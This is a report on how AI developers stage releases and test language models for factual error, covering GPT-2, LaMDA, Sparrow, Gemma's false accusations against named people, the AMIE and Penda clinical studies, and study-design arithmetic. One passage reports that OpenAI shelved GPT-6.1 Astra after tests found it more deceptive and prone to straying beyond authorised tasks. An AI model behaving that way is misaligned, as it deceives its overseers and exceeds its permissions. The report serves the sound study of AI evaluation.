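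Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave four outside institutions early access. Each institution signed a non-commercial agreement, received a secure interface to the larger versions, or did both. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for model-generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could detect text the model had generated. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but little evidence of actual misuse. By the time it released the largest version, a group of students had already published a similar model.

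The schedule gave OpenAI time to gather evidence about misuse, but none of the four partners was studying how often GPT-2's statements were true. People were already using the model for factual tasks. One developer had built a medical question-answering system on GPT-2, but stressed that it was only a proof of concept.

Releasing the smallest version first also works better against misuse than against factual error. A small model is less useful to a propagandist, but it usually answers fewer factual questions correctly. Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, a model card for the Gemma 3 family of downloadable models, reports scores on the Natural Questions benchmark that rise from 9.5 for the one-billion-parameter version to 36.1 for the 27-billion-parameter version. A laboratory that released such a family from smallest to largest would begin with the version that gets the most facts wrong.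 That might still be the better order if people believed the larger versions' errors more readily, so the laboratory would have to measure how much people rely on each version.

Google was stricter with Meena, the chatbot it announced in January 2020, and did not offer a public demo. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, gave safety and bias as the reasons and left factuality to later work. Their main measure averaged the share of replies that raters found sensible and the share they found specific. Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Raters had to mark a reply as not sensible if it seemed factually wrong, but they could only catch errors they recognised, so the score was weak evidence of accuracy.

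In 2022, Google widened access to its chatbot model LaMDA in stages. Quartz reported that thousands of Google employees had tested the second version and that Google would next invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to use it through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Anyone could later join a waiting list, according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*, though Google at first admitted only small groups in the United States. Users had to promise not to enter personal information, and Google warned them that the demos might display inaccurate content.

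The app began with three demos. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to imagine exploring it. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks, and in the third it talked only about dogs. When Google announced the app in New Zealand, it said it had tested LaMDA internally for a year, had experts try to provoke bad replies, and added filters. Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

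These narrow subjects limited the damage an error could do, but they didn't make LaMDA more accurate. A conversation about dogs could still include a false claim about which foods are safe for them. The limits also reduced what Google could learn, because nobody could test LaMDA on history or law. The "untrue" button relied on users recognising errors themselves. Google did not link the ratings to people's accounts, which protected their privacy but would have made it hard to send anyone a correction.

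DeepMind used paid participants to help train its Sparrow chatbot but did not release it to the public. Sparrow could search the web and quote evidence, and raters judged 78% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed it because "it has a lot of biases and flaws of other types".

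Irving thought DeepMind had to weigh those flaws against the advantage of communicating with people, which he expected to help with safety in the long run. He also said that conversation, unlike predicting the shape of a protein, has no full definition of success, and that DeepMind's researchers could not decide alone which rules Sparrow should follow. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but none sets a required level of accuracy, so an outsider couldn't tell whether 78% was too low, or whether Sparrow would have stayed closed at 95% for the same reasons.

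### Gemma and "not intended for factual use"

Google relied largely on telling people whom its Gemma model was for. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights. Until late October 2025, people who declared that they were developers could also use Gemma in AI Studio, a Google website for building software with its models.

On October 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told a Senate hearing that Gemma had generated a made-up accusation of child rape against the activist Robby Starbuck and a false claim that she had defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, answered that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was working hard to reduce them.

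The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about another case. When someone asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a false account of an accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. Her campaign was in 1998, and nobody had ever made such an accusation. The answer included links to supposed news articles as evidence, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories. Blackburn called the answer defamation, though whether it was is a legal question.

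Google removed Gemma from AI Studio on October 31 but kept it available through an API. VentureBeat, which identifies the model as Gemma 3, quotes a statement in which Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions. Google added, "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model".

*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) quotes the senator's second letter to Google, dated November 21. By her account, Google had replied that all language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the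 harm.

Blackburn was right that the removal left many copies in use. Her argument from Gemini is weaker, because one good answer after weeks of publicity doesn't show that Google could have made a smaller, downloadable model equally reliable. Two false accusations also don't establish the bias against conservatives that she alleged. But Google controlled AI Studio and could have added a filter there to block questions about alleged crimes by named people. This would have blocked some legitimate questions, though developers could still have tested the model on other subjects.

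Google's statement also fits poorly with its documentation. In the Gemma 3 model card, Google lists question answering, summarisation and chatbots among the suitable uses, and suggests that Gemma could help researchers by answering questions about specific topics. But it also warns that such models "are not knowledge bases" and may give incorrect or outdated facts. A careful reader might conclude that Gemma should answer questions only from documents the user supplies. Visitors to AI Studio were unlikely to work that out. A developer deciding whether Gemma suits a question-answering product will also naturally start by asking it factual questions.

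Declaring oneself a developer also did not change how the model responded. Even if the declaration kept out most non-developers, the few who got in could account for most of the harm. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions incorrectly, developers believe 10% of its wrong answers because they are testing it, and non-developers believe 70%. If non-developers ask a fifth of the questions, they account for about 64% of the wrong answers that anyone believes. Closing AI Studio to non-developers was therefore sensible, although a false accusation can harm its subject even when a developer asked the question.

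A restriction on factual use has to change what people can do with the system. An interface could accept only documents to summarise, or send factual questions to a more accurate model. Both methods would let some errors through; for example, a summary can misstate its source. Developers cannot impose either method on people who run the weights themselves.

Google released the next version, Gemma 4, on April 2, 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, says the two largest versions are available in AI Studio and the weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. By then, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times. A Gemma model was back in AI Studio about five months after the removal, and the announcement does not explain what would stop people from asking it factual questions.

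### Factual error in laboratories' release rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The 2025 versions set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, but none set a maximum rate of ordinary factual error. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few factual errors would cause harm close to that scale.

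Google also reviews its models for less extreme harms. According to Google's model card for Gemma 3, staff outside the development team run "assurance evaluations" and withhold the test questions from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass them. They report the results to the company's Responsibility and Safety Council for its release review. This procedure would also be good for testing factual reliability, but the card lists only child safety, content safety and representational harms as safety categories. Representational harms include "harmful associations or inaccuracies", which might cover a false claim about an ethnic group but would not cover most wrong dates or doses.

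The card reports general accuracy separately, among the benchmark scores, where the largest version scored 36.1 on Natural Questions. It gives no minimum score for release. Companies may have unpublished accuracy standards that sometimes delay a model, but outsiders can't hold a company to a limit it hasn't published.

OpenAI has held back at least one model for failing a different kind of internal standard. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which Reuters cited, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks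 it was authorised to do.

A model that passes such tests can still make many honest mistakes. On Artificial Analysis' benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right. The questions are deliberately hard, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI should have withheld the model. But if OpenAI had published a limit on factual error, it would have had to explain why a result like this was acceptable.

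The best argument against setting a maximum error rate is that no single rate suits a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know what people will ask. Limiting access removes much of this difficulty, because the developer has already chosen the users and the subject. A laboratory that opens a history assistant to 200 historians can state the error rate at which it will admit more people and the rate at which it will close the trial.

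### Who chooses the testers

The developer usually decides who gets limited access, which gives it influence over what testers find. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) identifies four sources of this influence: selecting and paying the testers, setting the questions they may examine, granting access, and controlling what happens to their results. A tester who hopes to be hired again, for example, has a reason to soften criticism of the system.

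Deborah Raji, a specialist in auditing AI systems, made a similar criticism of AI Test Kitchen. In comments that Quartz repeats, she said that people could get only a skewed understanding of LaMDA while Google controlled which prompts they could use. Google did invite outsiders, but to answer her criticism it would also have had to let them ask what they liked.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes a related problem as "independence by permissions". Academics may do excellent work without interference, but the developer determines which questions they can study by choosing what access to give them. They may not know what access to request, and the developer has little incentive to tell them everything it suspects about its own model. Researchers testing for factual errors could therefore never learn which subjects the developer already thinks the model handles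 poorly.

Access is also often temporary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that none of the programmes African research projects had used renewed long-term access automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic both grant access for a particular project and require a new application for the next. A group that has just published an error rate embarrassing to one of these companies must therefore ask that company for permission to test the next version. Researchers might hold back criticism because the company could refuse, though this isn't evidence that either company punishes critics.

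*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that developers who pick their own testers may be accused of favouritism, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" allocate access instead. In a more detailed version by Liang and colleagues, the developer would announce which models were available, and researchers would submit short proposals stating their purpose, the access they needed and the risks. At least three members of the board, one of them from the developer, would review each proposal. The board would then make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision.

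The board's main power would therefore be publicity, since everyone would know when a developer had rejected its advice. That might be enough to sway a laboratory that values its reputation among researchers, but probably not one that is hiding a serious fault. Giving the board the final decision would solve this, but developers might then refuse to take part. Liang and colleagues see a similar difficulty with membership, because a board dominated by developers would be unlikely to win public trust, but one without them might accomplish less and lose touch with what is practical.

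Their proposal also covers only research access. The board could help decide which academics test a medical chatbot, but not whether patients may use it, which matters more when the concern is factual error.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) suggests that independent bodies could also approve researchers before they receive access and hear appeals from those whose accounts a company has suspended. Appeals could matter a great deal in tests like the one that exposed Gemma, because a researcher who asks hundreds of questions about crimes by named people may look like an abuser to an automatic monitor.

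A laboratory opening a small demo can adopt part of this without waiting for a new institution. If it has 200 places, it might fill 100 itself, let an outside organisation choose 50 people and draw the other 50 by lot from a waiting list. The outside organisation can pick testers who will look for faults the laboratory would prefer not to find, and the lottery brings in people neither would have thought to invite. The laboratory should also agree in advance that all the testers may publish what they find without its approval.

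## Controlled user studies

In a controlled user study, participants work on tasks with known answers while researchers record what each person does with the system's output. This lets the researchers count the errors participants miss as well as those they notice, whereas people given limited access to a system use it as they like and report only the errors they notice. The researchers can also correct false beliefs before the participants leave.

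### Choosing the question and the comparison group

A study helps with a release decision only if some result would change that decision. A laboratory that wants to open its history assistant to more people could ask whether historians who use it date parish records more accurately than historians who work as usual. Before it sees any data, it should write down which results would lead it to admit more people and which would lead it to stop. Otherwise, a team that wants to go ahead can see almost any result as good enough. Registering the plan publicly lets outsiders check whether the team kept to it.

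The participants should resemble the people who would get access next. Students are easy to recruit, but a study of students is weak evidence about users such as retired genealogists.

The comparison group should use whatever its members would use without the system, as in Bean and colleagues' medical study. For most tasks, that means a search engine and their own knowledge. A comparison group with no aid shows how much the system adds to what people already know, but it overstates how useful the system would be to anyone with an internet connection.

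Researchers assign people to groups at random so that the keenest or most expert don't all end up in the same group. In medicine they often randomise clinicians or whole institutions instead of patients, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). A doctor who used the system for every second patient would probably apply what they learned from it to their other patients too.

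### Planted errors

A fairly reliable system may make too few mistakes for a small study. If 100 people read ten answers each and 2% of the answers are wrong, the researchers can observe only 20 reactions to an error. Planting errors in a tenth of the answers adds about 100 more. The best errors to plant are ones the system made during testing, because invented errors may be easier to spot.

Planting errors also makes them more common than in ordinary use, which may make people more wary. The researchers should therefore use the planted errors only to measure how often people accept an error, and then multiply that rate by the system's real error rate.

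Consent is harder to arrange, since the test fails if participants know which answers are false. One compromise is to tell them there will be errors, but not which ones or when. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of a voice agent that listens to a meeting, checks what people say against a shared document, and speaks up when someone gets a fact wrong. The 23 participants discussed a research paper over Zoom in 14 sessions. A member of the research team led each session and made false statements from a sheet of about 60, such as saying that one user base was about 10 times larger than another when the paper's figure was 200 times. The study therefore tested whether the AI would catch errors planted by a person.

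The leader planted 84 errors. Jarvis responded to 52 of them, participants corrected ten before Jarvis responded, and 22 went uncorrected. The ten corrections are not a fair measure of how alert people are, because Jarvis often responded first and participants may have relied on it to catch errors. Participants made 32 factual mistakes of their own, and Jarvis responded to 19 of those, or 59%, compared with 62% of the planted errors. Researchers can use this comparison to check whether their planted errors are too easy to detect, although 32 mistakes are too few to rule out a moderate difference in response rates.

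Each session introduced Jarvis's features in the same order, which makes the participants' ratings hard to interpret. Their average trust in its answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74 out of five when Jarvis began showing its source on screen. By then they had also used it for longer, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. Varying the order between sessions would have separated the two explanations.

Researchers can use the same method to test how people react to a system's own errors by putting the false statements in its answers. Participants who expect errors will probably check more than ordinary users, so the study will tend to underestimate overreliance. Kim and colleagues did not warn participants about errors, which is closer to ordinary use but involves more deception. An ethics committee might accept this deception for trivia but not for questions about medicines.

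### Ethics review and paid testers

An ethics committee weighs the risks to participants against what researchers could learn from the study, and it can require changes before anyone takes part. If a system's factual claims are unreliable, the committee will want to know which false statements participants could act on after they leave. It should also consider how the tasks themselves affect participants, especially if the researchers ask them to provoke bad behaviour from the system.

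*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes two paid tasks that helped train DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot. In one, participants read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible replies. In the other, they received one of Sparrow's 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether they had succeeded. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations.

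An independent committee reviewed the study design, including the pay. Participants gave informed consent, and DeepMind's policy was to pay them at least their local living wage. They could skip any task or rule to protect their well-being without losing pay, and DeepMind limited how much material it collected on sensitive topics. It also surveyed participants about how the work affected them.

This study is a good model for looking after testers, but it doesn't measure reliance, because participants were judging Sparrow's replies, not using them to decide anything. The 8% is how often people succeeded when they tried to make Sparrow break a rule, and most of the rules did not concern factual accuracy. Glaese and colleagues note that raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

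### What to measure

| Outcome | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions, in each group |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Wrong answers that people accepted ÷ wrong answers they saw |
| Rejection of right answers | Right answers that people rejected ÷ right answers they saw |
| Time | Minutes from receiving the task to the final decision |
| Checking | Share of answers for which people opened a source or searched elsewhere |

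The share of correct decisions matters most for release, because it reflects everything that happens between the question and the decision. The other outcomes help explain it. For example, if people accept fewer wrong answers from a new version but the share of correct decisions stays the same, they may also be rejecting more right answers. A system that improves decisions slightly but doubles the time they take may not be worth having.

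A participant who gives a wrong answer may have believed it before seeing the system's answer. Researchers can check this by asking for a provisional answer first, then counting how often participants change from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the system's, and how often they do the reverse. But people who have already committed to an answer may think harder than they normally would, or defend their first guess.

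Serious errors need a separate count here, as they do in tests of the system itself.

### How many people to recruit

Say that half of people decide correctly with their usual methods, and the laboratory would widen access if the system raised this to 60%. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a system that makes no difference would appear to make one in about one study in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Here

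n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384.2

which rounds up to 385 people per group, or 770 in all. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take 1,561 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The formula assumes one decision per person. If each person makes m decisions, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With eight decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 655 decisions, which 82 people can supply. This requires far fewer people than collecting one decision from each, but if everyone answers the same eight questions, the result may depend on those questions.

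The required sample size also changes if the laboratory only wants to show that the system is not much worse than usual methods, perhaps because it is faster. The laboratory then has to choose the largest drop in correct decisions it would tolerate. If 60% of people decide correctly either way, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of five percentage points, it needs about 1,500 people per group. A small study could find "no significant difference" even if the drop were that large, so this result would not show that the system is safe.

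### Stopping the study and correcting false beliefs

If a wrong answer could cause harm within minutes, someone qualified should watch the session and be able to interrupt. For lower risks, reviewing the logs each evening may be enough. In either case, the researchers should decide beforehand what would make them pause the whole study.

Before adopting a rule for pausing a study, it helps to calculate how often the rule would cause a needless pause. For example, a laboratory might tolerate a serious error in 1% of sessions and plan to pause if it sees two in the first 50. It would pause needlessly about 9% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and would pause about 72% of the time if the true rate were 5%. Waiting for a third error would cut needless pauses to about 1%, but the laboratory would then fail to pause more than half the time at the 5% rate. Since a pause delays the study by only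 a few days, pausing after two errors is probably better.

After the study, researchers who planted the errors can tell each participant which ones they saw and give the correct answers with their sources. A general reminder that some answers were wrong leaves participants to guess which. Researchers can then ask the questions again to see whether the correction worked. A follow-up two weeks later would show whether the false beliefs had come back, and could also reveal whether anyone had acted on a wrong answer or passed it on.

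### AMIE: from actors to patients

Medicine has the most complete sequence of such studies, partly because an early mistake could injure someone. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarises AMIE's earlier tests, then reports its first use with real patients in a clinic.

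At first, trained actors played the patients, as they do in medical school exams. AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care doctors and in some respects better. But the doctors had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients. Actors are also easier to interview than real patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) contrasts actors who disclose everything with patients whose accounts are incomplete and change over time. It argues that the main danger is a plausible, confident reply that ends the inquiry before anyone has ruled out a serious condition.

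In a later simulation, AMIE took the patient's history but gave the patient no medical advice, and sent its suggested diagnoses and treatment plan to a supervising doctor. A wrong diagnosis would therefore reach the patient only if the doctor missed the error. AMIE prepared cases better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who did the same job.

The study with real patients ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it, and many of the authors worked for Google. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment talked to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received a transcript and a summary.

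Clinic staff had screened out emergencies. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people without a computer and people whose main language was not English. Even so, two participants turned out during the chat to have an excluded problem, because they had given the clinic a different reason for their visit. A developer that relies on users to declare what they need should expect this to happen more often.

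A doctor watched every conversation through a shared screen. The doctor was to stop the chat if anyone seemed at risk of immediate harm, if the chat caused serious distress, if the doctor saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. The doctor corrected any errors immediately after the chat, on the same call. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read all the transcripts and found no reason to change the protocol.

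One hundred patients completed the chat without a supervisor having to stop it. By the earlier formula for a test without errors, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Supervisors did speak up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The absence of safety stops therefore doesn't show that AMIE made no factual errors, or that patients would have managed equally well without supervision.

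Eight weeks later, doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98 cases. AMIE's first suggestion was correct in 55 of them, and its list of up to seven included the right diagnosis in 88. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference in safety between its plans and the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

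The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. It did reveal a weakness in the oversight, because in 16 of the 60 surveys doctors completed, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript before the visit. A plan that relies on professionals to catch errors has to allow for times when they are too busy to check.

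### AI Consult: errors that clinicians see

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes. Its advice goes to the officer and never to the patient, so a trained person can reject bad advice.

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Officers clicked a button when they wanted advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. But a larger audit, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Its authors included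 staff from Penda and from PATH, a global health nonprofit.

If the true rate had also been 7.8% in the earlier review, the chance of finding no harmful answers in 99 cases would have been about one in 3,000. The two teams probably defined harm differently. The panel called only 37 of the 115 cases major, and if only those had counted as harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 8%. A developer should therefore define a harmful answer, with examples, before asking anyone to count them.

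The officers adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115 cases, or 58%. Advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient did so only 22% of the time. The harmful advice may have been easier to follow rather than more persuasive, because in many of the major cases the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, and the officer could follow that advice by doing nothing. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm. The audit had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether patients were better off with the tool.

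Penda then redesigned AI Consult to run automatically. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing. Penda randomly gave this version to half the officers in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

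For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and recording its alerts without showing them to anyone. Shadow mode lets developers test a system on real cases without the risk that anyone will act on its errors, but they can't learn how people would respond to them.

Doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

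In the first month, the officers with the tool often left red alerts unresolved. Penda responded with coaching, praise and figures showing each officer how they compared with colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. The study therefore measured AI Consult together with a campaign to make people use it. A clinic that installed only the software might see less benefit. Encouraging people to follow advice also increases the harm from any advice that is wrong.

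### The randomised trial

A formal trial followed almost at once. Its sponsor, PATH (2025), announced it in March 2025, and the publicly funded British NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre supported the University of Birmingham's researchers. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, this time with no extra incentives to use it.

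Patients gave written consent after learning that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but they didn't know whether their own clinician had it. Researchers phoned them after three days and again after 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

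Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment, the result is weak evidence of a benefit. The officers' written work did improve. When doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool.

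The researchers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The estimated effect was smaller, about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients in total, based on the formula above and the trial's allowances for clustering and dropouts. The researchers cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, took more than 100,000 patients.

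The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The numbers were too small to rule out rare harms or detect rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer, Njeri, credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a baby with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A few such cases could matter greatly to the families without changing the trial's averages.

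Doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 674 of which involved alerts they had not judged unsafe or inappropriate. In this trial, officers failed to use good advice much more often than they followed bad advice, which a study measuring only overreliance would not have shown.

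### What controlled studies leave out

AMIE's patients knew that someone was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a model to give unsafe replies. Paid volunteers may also read more carefully than someone who wants a quick answer.

Researchers tend to exclude the people whom a wrong answer could hurt most. The AMIE study excluded cases involving pregnancy, mental illness and emergencies, and its participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. The Kenyan trial excluded people who needed emergency treatment and those who lacked the mental capacity to consent. These exclusions protect patients during the study, but a good result then provides no evidence about the people left out, who will use the released system if it is open to everyone.

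Letting people bring their own questions avoids invented tasks but gives researchers less control. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) released *Knoll*, a browser extension that adds a user's chosen notes and documents to the questions they ask chatbots such as ChatGPT. In two months, 203 people downloaded it and sent more than 1,500 questions with added material. This exposed a fault that a set task might have missed. When someone asked ChatGPT to correct an essay's grammar, Knoll added the assignment's guidelines, and ChatGPT changed the essay's content too.

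But only 17 of the 203 users answered the survey, and eight gave interviews. Annotators compared replies to a sample of the questions and preferred Knoll's to GPT-4o's in 81.5% of the cases that needed outside knowledge. That is good evidence that people liked the replies, but unlike in a controlled study, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein didn't know the right answer to each user's question in advance. Set tasks are better than open use for measuring how often people accept errors, though worse for discovering unexpected problems.

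Most studies are also short. The Jarvis sessions lasted about an hour, and the Kenyan trial followed patients for two weeks. Over months, people might learn where a system fails, or they might stop checking because it has usually been right. Agweyu and colleagues also raise the possibility that clinicians who rely on the tool could lose some of their own skill.

The model tested in a study may be out of date by the time the results appear. The Kenyan trial, which used GPT-4o, enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and published its results in June 2026, when GPT-4o was an old model. The AMIE study switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through because the system had become too slow, so its results come from a mixture of two systems.

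A developer can test each update without repeating the whole study by running the new model on the recorded cases, having experts check the answers that changed, and then repeating a small part of the study with new participants. The last step matters because a model that makes fewer errors may make more convincing ones.

### Which results justify wider access

Suppose the history laboratory recruits 385 people per group and finds that 60% decide correctly with the assistant and 50% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 3 to 17 percentage points. If few participants accepted serious errors, this result would justify admitting more historians for the same kind of task.

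If the assistant's users had scored 55%, the interval would run from about −2 to 12 points, so the laboratory couldn't claim an improvement. But if it had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to five points in exchange for faster work, the same result would meet its standard. Choosing that standard after seeing the data would not be convincing.

The risk of serious errors limits how far a laboratory can widen access in one step. Even if each of the 385 people in the assistant's group made one decision and none acted on a serious error, the true rate of such decisions could still be nearly 0.8%. A laboratory could reasonably accept that risk for another 1,000 decisions about parish records, but it might need a much larger study before widening access for medical questions.

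| Result | Next step it could justify | What it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approve of the system's answers in simulated cases | A supervised study with real users | Any unsupervised use |
| Supervisors stop none of 100 sessions | A larger supervised study with a comparison group | Removing the supervisors |
| Professionals make fewer errors with the system | More professionals doing the same work, with continued monitoring | Giving its answers directly to the public |
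| A small study finds no significant difference in harm | A larger study | A claim that the system is safe |
| Participants say they trust or enjoy the system | Further work on the design | Wider access |

By this standard, the evidence on AMIE justifies a larger supervised trial. The evidence on AI Consult supports continued, monitored use by clinicians in clinics like Penda's, mainly because clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans improved in the trial, with no sign of harm. That trial does not justify offering the same advice directly to patients, who would have no training to help them recognise an unsafe alert.

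## Public previews and withdrawals

A controlled study is limited to the people its researchers recruit and, usually, to questions the researchers set. A public preview is open to anyone, so it draws questions the developer would never have thought of. But the developer no longer knows the right answers in advance and can't correct each user's false beliefs at the end of a session.

### Learning from open use

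OpenAI releases successive systems and learns from how people use them, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for it: the company learns about safety and misuse, society has time to adapt, and people can benefit from AI. Learning this way assumes that AI improves gradually, because lessons from weaker systems would be much less useful if progress came in one sudden leap. OpenAI says it was preparing for such a leap when it initially held back GPT-2.

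Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, disputes this history. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, a developer can learn from use without giving everyone access on the first day, and the argument for iterative deployment supports a staged release at least as well as a public preview.

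Some evidence suggests that companies learn things from a system's use that they don't learn from research. OpenAI began giving developers access to its models through a programming interface in June 2020. Looking back on the first two years, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. But factual errors are harder to spot in a log than misuse such as an account sending thousands of near-identical adverts, because a wrong date looks just like a right one.

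The questions users ask are probably the most useful thing a preview yields. From them, the developer can learn what people want from the system and how they phrase it, and then build a test that resembles real use. Early questions may not be representative, because the first visitors include journalists and researchers who are trying to break the system, and people who want to use it for work may arrive later.

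A drop in complaints does not necessarily mean that a system has become more accurate. Suppose a preview gives 100,000 answers a week and 10% of them are wrong. Users notice one wrong answer in five and report one in twenty of those they notice, so the developer receives 100 reports. An update then makes the writing more polished, and users notice only one wrong answer in ten. Reports fall to 50, although the system is wrong as often as before. To find out whether accuracy has improved, the developer has to check a random sample of answers, including ones nobody complained about.

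Developers can measure the error rate from a sample of the system's output, but they need a comparison group to find out whether people are better off with the system. If more people apply than the preview can hold, the developer can admit some at random and give the same short tasks to those admitted and those still waiting. This turns part of the preview into an experiment with little extra work. Few developers seem to do this, and it isn't possible when the preview is open to everyone, because there is no waiting list to supply the comparison group.

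### Galactica

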